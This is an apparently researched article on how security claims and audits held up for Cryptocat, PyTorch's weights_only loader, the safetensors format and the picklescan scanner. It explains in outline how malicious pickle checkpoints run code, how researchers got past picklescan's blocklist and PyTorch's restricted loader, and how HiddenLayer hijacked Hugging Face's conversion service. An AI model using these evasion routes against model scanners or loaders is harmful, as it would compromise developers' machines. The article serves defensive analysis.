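Specialists had audited Cryptocat twice while the weakest keys were in use. The Open Technology Fund, a US-funded programme that supports internet freedom tools, paid for both audits and for two later ones.

Heiderich, Kotowicz and Rupp listed 13 vulnerabilities in Cryptocat in *Cure53 Public Pentest Report* (November 2012). They rated two as critical. One could let an attacker run code on a Firefox user's computer, and the other let an outsider take a participant's place in a group chat. The developers fixed most of the vulnerabilities almost immediately, sometimes before the auditors had finished their next email. The developers accepted one low-rated risk, that a website could detect whether a visitor had Cryptocat installed.

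The auditors also came very close to finding the group-chat fault. Under "other findings" they noted that Cryptocat's random number function turned each random byte into a single decimal digit, which reduced 8 bits of unpredictability to 3.32. They recommended a better function, "especially for key generation", but their aim was to improve speed. The weak keys were made of these digits, where the code needed much larger numbers.

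Two months later, one tester from the security firm Veracode examined Cryptocat for five days. Veracode's *Cryptocat* (2013) states that this was not enough time for a comprehensive test, but gives the program 100 out of 100. Veracode starts at 100 and subtracts points for the flaws it finds, so a short test that finds little gives a high score. Veracode's detailed report (2013) also awards 100 in a category that covers attacks on insufficiently random secrets. When Thomas published his attack, Caudill dismissed the test as worthless evidence. In the mailing-list thread *DecryptoCat*, Maxim Kammerer concluded more broadly that even expensive review by qualified people had not helped.

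That is fair for this fault but too harsh on audits, since the 2012 audit removed more than a dozen others. The score was the misleading part, because people could easily repeat it without the sentence about the five days.

The later auditors were more explicit about what they had left out. In *Least Authority performs security audit for Cryptocat*, Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014) regretted that the team had run out of time to examine everything it wanted to. *Report of Security Audit of Cryptocat* (Wilcox, Wilcox-O'Hearn and colleagues) describes seven issues, including faults that could disclose the contents of transferred files or let an attacker replace them. The developers fixed each issue or disabled the affected feature. They had switched off file sharing in November 2013 and restored it in June 2014.

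The firm iSEC Partners carried out the fourth audit. In *The Security Audit of Cryptocat*, lead tester nabla-c0d3 (2014) explains that the audit focused on the upcoming iPhone app but also found problems in the desktop versions. The auditors criticised how users confirmed each other's identity. On 2 April 2014 the developers announced that they had "completely redone" this feature, and the new version reminded users to make the check.

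Kobeissi published all four audits in full. According to Computerworld's *Cryptocat sticks to openness despite grief over audits*, only five of the 30 projects the fund had supported did so. Years later, the developers of the model-file format safetensors also chose to publish an audit in full.

### Accessible tools and users in danger

Kobeissi defended Cryptocat as safer than what people would use without it. In CJR's *The cute, friendly encryption tool* (2013), he argued that some people cannot manage established encryption programs such as PGP and need something "at least safer than Facebook chat or Skype". The Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Cryptocat, lessons for technologists and journalists* (2012) supports part of this, reporting that journalists and activists had complained to the organization that security tools were too difficult and often did not work. Glenn Greenwald used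 Cryptocat after other encryption software failed in June 2013, while he was in Hong Kong to meet the whistleblower Edward Snowden.

Kobeissi also defended mistakes as a normal part of working in the open. "This is how open source security works," he wrote in his apology, and predicted that the project would fail "dozens, if not hundreds of times more". He asked users to be "vigilant and careful".

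Security Innovation's *CryptoCat’s failure to acknowledge that they don’t really understand secure software development* (2013) rejected this account of open source outright. Caudill argued that people who build a tool for activists take on a responsibility that an ordinary project does not have. Users could hardly have checked the length of their keys when two teams of paid specialists had looked at the code and missed the problem. In the comments on LWN's *This Cute Chat Site Could Save Your Life* (2012), a reader who used Cryptocat to talk with friends in Syria thought it "very likely good enough" to keep the government from routinely storing their chats. Another reader answered "Please don't", and a third objected that the reply explained neither the danger nor what to use instead.

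The argument depends on how people behave once they have the tool. If they would have said the same things on Facebook, even weak encryption leaves them no worse off. Soghoian thought they would probably say more, just as drivers with seatbelts drive faster. If he was right, a flawed tool could expose people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Neither side had measured this, and it may well differ between a reporter avoiding a nosy employer and a dissident avoiding the police.

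Cryptocat's later warnings were in some ways less useful to people deciding whether to use it than the 2012 README, which named stronger alternatives and told people in mortal danger not to use Cryptocat. By December 2013, when Kobeissi counted about 16,000 daily users, the homepage explained that Cryptocat did not hide a user's internet address or protect against programs that record keystrokes. But it also advised people never to trust "any piece of software" with their lives, which did not help them choose between programs.

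### The dispute over harsh criticism

Soghoian ended his essay by advising journalists tempted to hype a security tool to "pull the power cord from your computer". Ryan Singel, the Wired editor, called this "rude and obnoxious" and close to sexist, and complained that Soghoian had treated Norton as technically illiterate. Singel also pointed out that Norton had consulted an independent researcher, as Soghoian recommended. Muffett's *#WiReD is butthurt that @csoghoian called them out. They’re wrong* quotes the complaint and sides with Soghoian. Norton had accused the cryptography community on Twitter of being privileged people who build tools only for themselves. Soghoian replied that two of the critics she had left out, Moxie Marlinspike and Jacob Appelbaum, had experienced state surveillance themselves.

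Thomas was ruder, calling Cryptocat's developers "incompetent" because he had found a bug in nearly every place he checked. He later posted a calmer version without the insult, which lost nothing of value because the evidence was in the key sizes and dates. The project thanked him publicly. SC Magazine's *Critical bug found in private chat app Cryptocat now fixed* reports that the project also paid him through its bounty programme.

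Abuse also makes it harder for developers to be open. Computerworld found that much of the criticism of Cryptocat drew on the audits it had chosen to publish, and that other projects often kept theirs private for this reason. Kobeissi said that people fixed on the most negative conclusions "to an unfair degree", and some of the attacks on him were personal. He promised to keep publishing anyway. Wilcox-O'Hearn, an early critic of the web version, audited the program in 2014. He published its faults in detail, but also thanked the developers for inviting the review and for their attention to usability.

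## PyTorch's restricted model loader

Developers who load a downloaded AI model can end up running someone else's code, because the usual file format of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, can hold commands as well as numbers. In 2022 PyTorch's developers added "weights_only", an option meant to load the numbers and refuse the commands, and later described it as secure. In April 2025 the project published a report that the option could fail completely, and in October it narrowed its claim about the option's security.

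### How a pickle file runs code

A trained model consists mainly of tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Developers save them in a file called a checkpoint, which PyTorch by default writes with pickle, Python's built-in system for storing objects. The model-hosting company Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* of "dangerous arbitrary code execution attacks" through such files.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a program called the unpickler carries out in order. Simple instructions produce a number, a piece of text or an empty list. For more complex objects, the file names a function and the values to pass to it, and the unpickler imports and calls that function. This lets pickle store types of objects that its designers didn't anticipate.

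But the unpickler does not check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding data. An attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer while the file is loading. The attacker doesn't need to exploit a bug, because the unpickler is designed to work this way. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki called this "inherently unsafe" in *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default*, and gave the example of an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who attacked training on a large computing cluster partly by planting such code in checkpoints.

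### What the option allows

PyTorch opens checkpoints with `torch.load`. When a developer sets `weights_only=True`, the function uses a second unpickler that imports nothing. If the file names a function or class, this unpickler looks for the name in a fixed table, the allowlist, and stops with an error if the name is missing. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the change that introduced the option, permitted only what a set of weights needs: tensors, the blocks of memory that hold them, numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and a few similar types.

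The restricted unpickler also limits what a file can do with permitted objects. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, a file can append items only to a list and can set the internal state of objects of only three types. These limits matter because an instruction that is harmless on one kind of object can corrupt memory on another.

Many legitimate checkpoints fail to load because they contain something that isn't on the allowlist, such as a developer's own tensor type. The error message suggests turning off the restriction only if the user trusts the file, or adding the missing name to the allowlist only if the user trusts the function. A file can call any function on the list, so the strength of the safeguard depends partly on what each user has added.

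A helper function lists the names in a checkpoint that still need approval. It reads the file without running it, so it misses types that appear only during loading.

### From an optional setting to the default

The developers' first statements about the option varied in confidence. In the description of the 2022 change, they wrote that it "addresses the security issue" in Python's unpickler, but also that it resolved an earlier GitHub issue only "to some extent". They left the option off by default.

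On its manual page for torch.load, PyTorch warned that the function, "unless weights_only parameter is set to True", relied on pickle, "which is known to be insecure". The page still had this exemption in November 2024. PyTorch did not promise there that the option was safe, but readers had little reason to think it was unsafe.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, recommends the simpler file format safetensors as the safest choice. It calls torch.load with weights_only=True "secure to our knowledge", but says it has a much larger attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker could look for a flaw. It says that loading an untrusted checkpoint without the option "MUST never be done". The same page also advises much more caution, telling users that models are programs, that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code, and that they should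 preferably do so in a sandbox.

The phrase "to our knowledge" makes the claim partly about what the maintainers know. Even if the claim was true when they wrote it, it can become false when somebody sends them a working attack, so it helps users only if the maintainers revise it whenever their knowledge changes.

The assurance about weights_only appeared under the heading "Using Pytorch Securely", and near the top of the policy the maintainers wrote that none of the topics under that heading counted as vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this meant they would not treat a failure of weights_only as a vulnerability, even though they vouched for the option.

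PyTorch turned the option on by default in version 2.6, after warning of the change since version 2.4. This extended the safeguard to people who had never heard of it, although the default doesn't apply when a program supplies its own unpickling module. Some existing programs broke because checkpoints that store a whole model object, not just its weights, now need extra steps to load. In the announcement, mikaylagawarecki expected the change to "incrementally improve" the safety of torch.load, a much weaker claim than calling it "secure".

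### Ji'an Zhou's report

On 18 April 2025 PyTorch published an advisory from Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, which OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) reproduces in full. Zhou linked to PyTorch's security page and pointed out that the project considered `weights_only=True` safe. Zhou reasoned that people would choose this option for protection because everyone knew `weights_only=False` was dangerous. But a malicious model could still run commands on their computers.

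OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. It affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0, which was already out, fixed it.

Zhou and a colleague explained the discovery at DEF CON that August. According to *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025), nobody had challenged the option for years. Zhou and Song noticed that torch.load with the restriction on still accepted files in TorchScript, PyTorch's own format for saving a model as a program. They found several vulnerabilities in the engine that runs these files.

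Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package* (2025) instead places the fault in an old loading function for archive files that an attacker could force PyTorch to use. Both accounts attribute the flaw to an additional file format. The developers had built a careful allowlist for pickle instructions, but an attacker could apparently avoid it by sending a file in that format.

Zhou's summary of the claim was a little stronger than the original. The maintainers wrote "secure to our knowledge" and mentioned the larger attack surface, while Zhou wrote that they considered the option safe. Snyk likewise described the option as "documented to be secure". Zhou's paraphrase is still fair, because the manual page's warning excluded the option without qualification.

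The flaw was especially bad for users of older versions who had turned the option on, as the policy required, because a malicious file could still run commands on their machines. Zhou's discovery changed little for people who loaded a stranger's checkpoint without the option, since they were already at risk from an ordinary malicious pickle file.

PyTorch acknowledged the vulnerability and obtained a CVE number for it, rather than using the exclusion in its policy to reject the report. This is consistent with the CVE Program's rule that a flaw can violate an implicit security policy as well as a written one. PyTorch's written policy contradicted itself.

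### The rewording of October 2025

The documentation changed more slowly than the code. In mid-October 2025, PyTorch's note on saving and loading still described the allowlist and the ban on imports without mentioning any limitations. Mikayla Gawarecki, who had announced the new default, made a change titled "Document limitations of weights_only in SECURITY.md and torch.load doc" on 27 October, 192 days after the advisory.

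The new text is in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. Gawarecki kept the old description of the allowlist word for word under a new heading, "weights_only security". The narrower claim, that the option "narrows the surface of remote code execution attacks", appears below it with two limitations. The option does not guard against denial of service, in which a file makes a program crash or hang. The developers also "try to prevent memory corruptions", in which a file makes the program read or write outside the memory it should use, but these "might still be possible".

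According to a further remark, even a file that loads cleanly can produce objects that corrupt memory later, when the user's program uses them.

The manual page for *torch.load* also has a new warning: "Never load data from an untrusted source." The page no longer exempts weights_only=True, and it links to the list of limitations.

The table compares the five parts of the claim. The older wording comes from the 2.6.0 security policy and the earlier manual page, and the newer wording comes from the serialization note and the current manual page.

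| Part of the claim | Older wording | Newer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | torch.load with weights_only=True | The same |
| Outcome prevented | Not specified; the option is "secure" | Fewer ways to run code remotely; denial of service and some memory corruption remain possible |
| Attacker | By implication, anyone who supplies an untrusted checkpoint | None; users should never load untrusted data |
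| Conditions | Turning the option on | Turning the option on, and handling the loaded objects safely afterwards |
| Evidence | "To our knowledge" | None |

The description of the outcome improved most. "Secure" could mean protection from anything a file might do, while the new text distinguishes running code from crashing a program and from damaging its memory. The new condition, that developers should check data after loading it, is also useful. Neither version offers evidence, such as an audit or a description of the tests. Outsiders can hardly test the new claim, because an option can "narrow" the attack surface by a little or a lot, whereas a single attack could refute the old one.

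The retained sentence about imports is more precise. A researcher who made the restricted unpickler import something would refute it outright.

The new wording is probably too narrow in its claim about attackers. "Never load data from an untrusted source" removes nearly every situation in which the option would help from K, the set of situations that the project claims to cover. Users who follow this advice perfectly seldom need the restriction. Many people who download models will ignore the advice, and they get no guidance on how much protection remains.

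In the ByteDance example, the warning would not have stopped anyone from loading the altered checkpoints, because an intern with access to a company's training cluster is a trusted source by most definitions. A restricted loader might have stopped them. The manual could have told readers to keep the option on even for trusted files and to add a sandbox for untrusted ones.

The delay is easier to understand because version 2.6.0 had fixed the flaw before the advisory came out. For people on that version, "secure to our knowledge" was arguably true again. But the policy didn't specify a version, so somebody still using 2.5.1 could read the same assurance and rely on a broken safeguard. The maintainers could have fixed this on the day of the advisory by adding "in version 2.6.0 or later". A full list of limitations would have required more thought, but it should not have taken six months.

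### Memory corruption in 2026

Three months after the rewording, on 27 January 2026, PyTorch published another advisory about the option and again credited Zhou. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and describes two faults in the restricted unpickler. The unpickler let a file apply an instruction for filling dictionaries to objects that were not dictionaries, and it did not check that the amount of data a file declared matched the amount it contained. Either fault could corrupt memory, which might let an attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed both.

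These faults were in the restricted unpickler itself, so an attacker did not need another file format. The allowlist was designed to control which functions and classes a file may name, but a file can still do damage with permitted objects if the unpickler handles them unsafely. The developers had restricted appending to lists but missed the comparable instruction for dictionaries.

The second limitation in the October wording describes this flaw almost exactly, but it was probably not a prediction. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) links to PyTorch issue 163105 and code change 163122. GitHub numbers issues and proposed changes in one sequence, and the rewording is number 165645, so somebody had opened both before Gawarecki proposed the new text. The maintainers may well have written the limitation because they already had an example of it.

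This would mean the rewording was more honest than it first looks, and also overdue. Once the project had a report of memory corruption, it could no longer truthfully call even the newest version "secure to our knowledge".

Many users would also have missed that memory corruption can lead to code execution. The note presents the option as a defence against remote code execution, then lists memory corruption as a separate limitation. In January, the same kind of corruption became a possible route to code execution. The maintainers could have explained in half a sentence that some memory faults let an attacker take over the program.

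PyTorch published an advisory and repaired the code, although it could have used the new list to argue that memory corruption was documented and therefore not a vulnerability. Its users could read that the safeguard had limits and also see the project treat failures within those limits as security flaws. The AngularJS team, by contrast, had patched its sandbox while denying that it was a security feature, which left users unsure whether it was one.

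The developers have since made one of the listed dangers less likely. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only its non-zero values and their positions, and an invalid position can make a program read outside the tensor's memory. According to the current torch.load documentation, PyTorch now always checks these positions when the option is on. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of stored values, so the check can be slow for large checkpoints.

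It covers sparse tensors in the file, but the limitation still applies to the case in the October note, where a user's program loads ordinary tensors and then builds a sparse one from them.

Researchers continued to find memory faults in 2026. Cherny (2026) reported one at the end of April for the security company Cato Networks in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, which calls weights_only=True "the ecosystem's recommended safety mechanism". Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* summarises research from the conference Black Hat Asia 2026, in which a TorchScript file reached a memory flaw even with the option turned on. The researchers demonstrated the full three-stage attack against a live installation of the search software OpenSearch.

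Both findings would have refuted the older claim, but they fit within the limitations Gawarecki had listed. As of August 2026, the October text remained unchanged in PyTorch's documentation for version 2.13.

### The old claim in other projects

Other projects had already repeated the older claim. Bandit, an open-source tool that scans Python programs for common security mistakes, has a rule that checks for unsafe uses of torch.load. The page that explains the rule, *B614*, lists "two safe alternatives": weights_only=True and safetensors. The same text still appears in a build from June 2026, 14 months after Zhou's advisory and about eight months after PyTorch's own correction.

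Bandit's developers kept the word "safe" when they revised the page. An earlier version of the rule covered only torch.load, and they later extended it to a second function and changed the category of weakness it reports.

Bandit's page also incorrectly describes the option as performing a strict type check "ensuring that only torch.Tensor objects are loaded". PyTorch's allowlist has permitted numbers, text, lists and dictionaries since 2022, and users can add other types. The error is small, but it makes the safeguard look simpler and stronger than it is. Someone who follows Bandit's suggested fix would have no reason to look up PyTorch's limitations.

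Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained models, adopted the option in April 2026 and described it better. Its *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* calls the option a "safer load mode". That description remains true when someone finds another flaw, and it still gives developers a reason to turn the option on.

The project scio published its own advisory about the 2025 flaw, although the faulty code was PyTorch's. GitLab's *scio is vunerable to Remote Command Execution through PyTorch* explains that the installation requirements for scio up to version 1.0.0 allowed any PyTorch release from 2.3 onwards, including some with the flaw.

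Old code can also remain available after a correction. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two of its releases, based on versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable to the January flaw. Debian's source package for version 2.6.0 also includes the old security policy, so anyone who reads it there will see "secure to our knowledge" in a package with a known flaw.

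Automatic alerts may not reach everyone either. People install PyTorch under the package name "torch". The 2025 advisory in OSV uses that name and lists versions up to 2.5.1, but the entry for the January 2026 flaw uses "pytorch" and lists only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. GitLab's entry also uses "pytorch". A tool that matches installed packages by name could report the older flaw and miss the newer one.

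### How much risk the option removes

The maintainers have a good case that users should keep using the option despite these flaws. With the ordinary unpickler, an attacker who knows how pickle works can run commands through any version of PyTorch, and no update will prevent this. With the option on, the attacker has to find a flaw in PyTorch's loader and then reach someone who has not installed the fix. Zhou and Song had to do research to find such flaws, and each advisory listed a fixed version that users could install.

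Other organisations now treat loading checkpoints without `weights_only=True` as a vulnerability in itself. The security company Rapid7 lists a 2026 CVE against a script in the ml-engineering project because the script omits this option. Whoever supplies the checkpoint can run code with the permissions of the person who runs the script.

Nobody has measured what share of attacks the option stops, and that share depends on the attacker. The option should stop nearly all files that use the standard trick of naming a dangerous function, since that function is not on the allowlist. It may stop nothing if an attacker knows that a company runs an old version and builds a file to exploit a published flaw. A user can address the second case by updating PyTorch and loading strangers' models in a sandbox, as the security policy recommended even when it described the option as secure.

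The option also protects only people who leave it on, and PyTorch's advice on this is inconsistent. For an old checkpoint that contains a whole model object, the serialization note recommends weights_only=False, in a sentence that does not mention trust. The error message mentions trust, but also says that turning the restriction off "will likely succeed". Someone trying to open an old model from a stranger would need to remember that the 2.6.0 policy rules out turning the restriction off for such a file, even though doing so would make it load.

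## The safetensors audit and the picklescan scanner

Developers who don't want to rely on PyTorch's restricted loader can use a file format that can't call functions, or they can scan a pickle file before loading it. Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that can't call functions, in September 2022, and outside specialists carried out a commissioned audit of it the next spring. The company also scans uploaded pickle files with an open-source tool called picklescan. Much of what the public knows about picklescan's weaknesses comes from unsolicited reports by researchers.

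### How safetensors stores a model

A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the tensors' values. To load a model, the library uses the header to find and read each tensor's bytes. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker cannot put one in the file for the loader to follow.

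The loader can also check the header by arithmetic. A tensor of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, at four bytes each, must occupy 4,194,304 bytes. If the stated start and end positions are not that far apart, the loader rejects the file.

### Two person-weeks in March 2023

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, engaged the security firm Trail of Bits, and two consultants spent two person-weeks examining the library from 20 to 24 March 2023 (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, 2023). Trail of Bits' catalogue entry, *SafeTensors* (2023), also names EleutherAI as the client. But the joint announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, states that Hugging Face ordered the audit in collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.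 None of these documents gives the price or explains how the three organizations shared it.

The consultants reviewed one version of the code. They ran automated tools, read the library by hand for faulty input checks and memory errors, and wrote tests that saved random tensors and checked that they loaded with the same values. Among other things, they wanted to know whether an attacker could use the library to run code on someone's computer or crash a program.

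| Severity | Findings | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | |
| Medium | 3 | Extra data after the last tensor; arithmetic overflow; too few tests with malicious files |
| Low | 3 | Unchecked requests for part of a tensor; ambiguities in JSON; unpinned Python dependencies |
| Informational | 3 | Empty tensors; a possible crash when saving; special values such as infinity |
| Undetermined | 1 | A conversion script that can run code hidden in a pickle file |

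The consultants reported no way to run code by loading a safetensors file. The flaw they stressed most was that the library accepted files with extra data appended. One file could therefore be valid as both a safetensors model and a model in another format, and two programs would load different models from it. The audit report itself is both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four such model files.

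Read literally, the project's documentation was wrong to call a converted file "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it". According to Dahlgren and colleagues, this flaw could have let an attacker put malware into the file as an attached archive, although the safetensors loader would not have run it. It would have been accurate to say that loading the file runs no code.

The overflow flaw affected the size check. On a 64-bit computer, a multiplication whose result reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from zero, so a tensor with a very large shape could appear to need only a few bytes and pass the check. A program that tried to use the tensor could crash.

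The consultants rated the library's handling of memory errors as strong, but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak. The existing tests covered over 87% of the main library's lines but rarely used malicious files.

By the consultants' count, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings by 26 April. The library now refuses files with extra data at the end and checks its multiplications for overflow. The developers addressed the JSON ambiguities and the special values only in the documentation. They banned empty tensors, then lifted the ban because PyTorch produces them. The consultants had recommended adding a signature and a version number to the format before more people adopted it, and eventually replacing JSON. None of these changes appears among the fixes they reviewed.

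### How the partners described the result

EleutherAI and its partners say in the announcement's title that safetensors "is safe", and their roadmap marks the step "Verify it's safe" as "today's announcement". They are more careful in the text, where they acknowledge that nobody can prove the absence of flaws and link to the full report. But they describe "some imprecisions" in the specification and "some missing validation", while the consultants wrote of "significant flaws".

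Their list of important findings begins with the statement that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. But the consultants had reported a flaw leading to arbitrary code execution in the script that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. The statement is true on a narrow reading, because the consultants had not determined how severe the flaw was and the script's danger comes from pickle files. However, a reader of the announcement would not learn that the flaw existed.

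### The conversion service

The conversion script opened pickle files with PyTorch's unrestricted loader, so a malicious checkpoint could run commands while being converted. The consultants described an attacker who uploads such a checkpoint to Hugging Face and gains control when the site converts it. They could not tell whether the site used the script, so they left the severity undetermined. They advised first adding a warning, then either turning on `weights_only` or deleting the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the consultants marked the finding as resolved.

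In February 2024, ten months after that review, the security firm HiddenLayer published *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, which describes an attack on the site's conversion service. The report explains that the service ran the same script behind a web page. The warning applied to people who ran the script from a command line. Anyone could ask the service to convert any public model, and an official bot then proposed the converted file to the model's owner.

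HiddenLayer's researchers used a specially made checkpoint to run their own code on the live service. They concluded that they could have stolen the bot's access token and used it to propose changes to any model on the site in the bot's name, but they did not take the token. In a copy of the setup, they also showed that an attacker's changes could survive a page refresh, which on the live service could have let the attacker alter every model that passed through afterwards.

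The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and owners tended to accept them because they came from Hugging Face. Google had accepted one for a model with more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model. It had warned Hugging Face before publishing.

None of this contradicts the audit's findings about the format. HiddenLayer, which promotes scanning and had good reason to look for a flaw in safetensors, wrote that to the best of its knowledge the format allows safe loading. The weakness was in the service that produced the files. A hijacked converter could have delivered a valid safetensors file containing a different model, such as one trained to let a certain face past a recognition system. The library would have loaded the file without running hidden code, but the user would still have had the attacker's model. The audit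 did not cover how models behave, and no check of a file format could reveal that.

Some press coverage made the opposite mistake from the announcement. TechHQ's headline, *Hugging Face Safetensors vulnerable to supply chain attacks*, blamed the format, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reported that HiddenLayer had found a way "to compromise Safetensors".

### Why a list of forbidden functions stays incomplete

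Safetensors does not help someone who needs a model that exists only as a pickle file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories. People downloaded pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month.

Picklescan reads such a file without running it, extracts the functions the file names and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. A clean scan shows that the file names nothing on the list. That is enough to establish that the file is safe only if the list includes every function on the user's computer that could lead to running an attacker's code. Those functions can come from any Python library the user might have installed, and new releases add more. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls a complete list "impossible in practice".

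A list of permitted functions, A, has an easier condition to meet, which is that it shares no function with B. A reviewer can check this by studying only the functions in A, however many others exist. Even then, individually harmless functions might do damage in combination. Kellas and colleagues leave this possibility open for their own loader, PickleBall, which works out a permitted list from each library's source code.

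The researchers tested four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Picklescan was not one of the four, but two of them use denylists in a similar way.

| Tool | Type of list | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Forbidden | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | Permitted | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted | 0 | 51 |

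The last column shows the best argument for forbidden lists. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) warns that strict permitted lists push developers to turn off security controls, and recommends a "well-maintained blacklist" instead. JFrog sells model scanning, but its concern is realistic. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, turned off PyTorch's restriction because it blocked their own models.

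Trail of Bits considers this drawback avoidable. It built an allowlist for its scanner Fickling from 3,000 popular pickle files, and reports that the scanner caught every malicious file in its test and passed 99% of the clean ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files itself by inserting attacks into clean ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Fickling would catch attacks the company did not think of.

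### Reports on picklescan in 2025 and 2026

Attackers were already getting past the scan in January 2025. The security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had missed, probably because their makers used an unexpected kind of compression. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes a second weakness. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, but a loader carries out instructions as it reads them, so a damaged file could run its attack before the loader reached the damage. Hugging Face quickly removed the models.

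Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four more flaws, all fixed by version 0.0.23. JFrog then publicised three on 2 December 2025, each rated 9.3 out of 10. Two of them again arose because picklescan and PyTorch read files differently. A misleading file extension or a wrong checksum made the scanner fail, while PyTorch loaded the file anyway. The third arose from how picklescan matched names, which gave only a milder "suspicious" label to a file that used part of a module listed as dangerous.

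JFrog's December post called these "zero-day" flaws, a term that normally means no fix exists yet. Picklescan's maintainer had already fixed all three on 2 September, in version 0.0.31, and NIST, the US standards agency, had published a database entry for one of them, *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), on 17 September. The post usefully publicized the flaws, but its headline overstated how new they were.

More reports followed within weeks. On 29 December, GitLab's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) reported a dangerous function missing from the list, and GitLab's *GHSA-84r2-jw7c-4r5q* described two others that an attacker could combine. Version 0.0.33 fixed both problems. In February 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-9m3x-qqw2-h32h* (2026) reported that an attacker could still hide a call to a listed function with a simple disguise, and GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) reported another difference in how picklescan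 and PyTorch read a file.

The most serious flaw became public on 3 March 2026. Python includes a function that takes any other function's name as text and returns that function. Picklescan's blocklist omitted it, so a malicious file could use it to obtain a blocked function while the scanner detected only the unlisted name. GitLab's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026) concludes that this "defeats picklescan's entire blocklist concept". A second advisory from the same day, GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026), reports that the list also omitted at least seven standard Python modules that can run code.

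Yash Chhabria of Promptfoo, who reported flaws in this batch, was building a rival scanner. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* counts more than 60 published advisories against picklescan and 12 against Fickling. A permitted list also needs care, as one of the Fickling flaws shows, because the imports Fickling treated as "likely safe" included the whole Python standard library.

Picklescan's maintainer has generally responded with code fixes, and Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting picklescan package, versions [,1.0.4)* (2026) lists version 1.0.4 as the fix for a March flaw. The reporters wanted a larger change, and the March advisory in OSV's *PYSEC 2026 456* suggests adding the missing function to the blocklist immediately, then either treating every unknown function as dangerous or switching to a list of permitted functions.

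### What a clean scan is said to mean

Picklescan's description has not been narrowed in response to the flaws. PyPI's *Python Pickle Malware Scanner*, the page for the first release, describes it as a "security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions". The page for version 1.0.4, PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, uses the same words and does not mention any limits. It does define a clean result modestly, as "scan did not find malware". That was true even of the files that got through, because the definition covers only what the scan found, not whether the file is safe.

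The maintainer could add a more useful sentence without changing any code, saying that the scanner looks for known dangerous functions and that a file can run code through others. Users would then have a reason to take the "suspicious" label seriously. Picklescan gives this label to functions on neither its safe nor its dangerous list, but does not count them as problems.

Hugging Face has been more open about the limits. Its page on pickle scanning warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists on a best-effort basis. This warning was accurate before the reports of 2025 and 2026 and did not need narrowing, but it does not mention that researchers have since found dozens of ways past the scanner. The page dates from 2022, and in July 2026 it still presented safetensors as an experiment, three years after the company had declared the format ready to become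 the default. It also proposes flagging any file that uses a function outside a permitted list, much as the March 2026 advisories recommended.

### Whether the audit supports a stronger claim

The audit supports a stronger claim than picklescan could, but only about loading files with the audited version of the library. The loader does so little that the consultants could check a large part of its behavior in a week, so most of the assurance comes from the format's design. If the same two people had spent a week on picklescan, they would probably have found missing functions, but neither their review nor the sixty fixed flaws could show that none remained.

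Uninvited reports have the advantage of continuing as software changes. The audit covers code from March 2023 and warns that its findings are not a complete list of the library's flaws. Picklescan's critics tested new versions as they appeared, without having to agree on a scope first.

One objection to commissioned audits is that the client chooses the scope, which the publicity then omits. The choice of scope did little harm here, because the consultants found the conversion script's flaw anyway. But they did not know that Hugging Face ran the script as a public service. A Hugging Face employee was among the project's contacts and could presumably have told them. The consultants are also partly to blame for accepting a warning message as a resolution.

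Auditors have a commercial reason to keep clients happy. Trail of Bits (2025) promotes its services with praise from Hugging Face for a later audit, including for being "transparent about the scope". But there is little sign that the firm softened the safetensors report, which contains three ratings of "weak" and a demonstration that reflected badly on the format.

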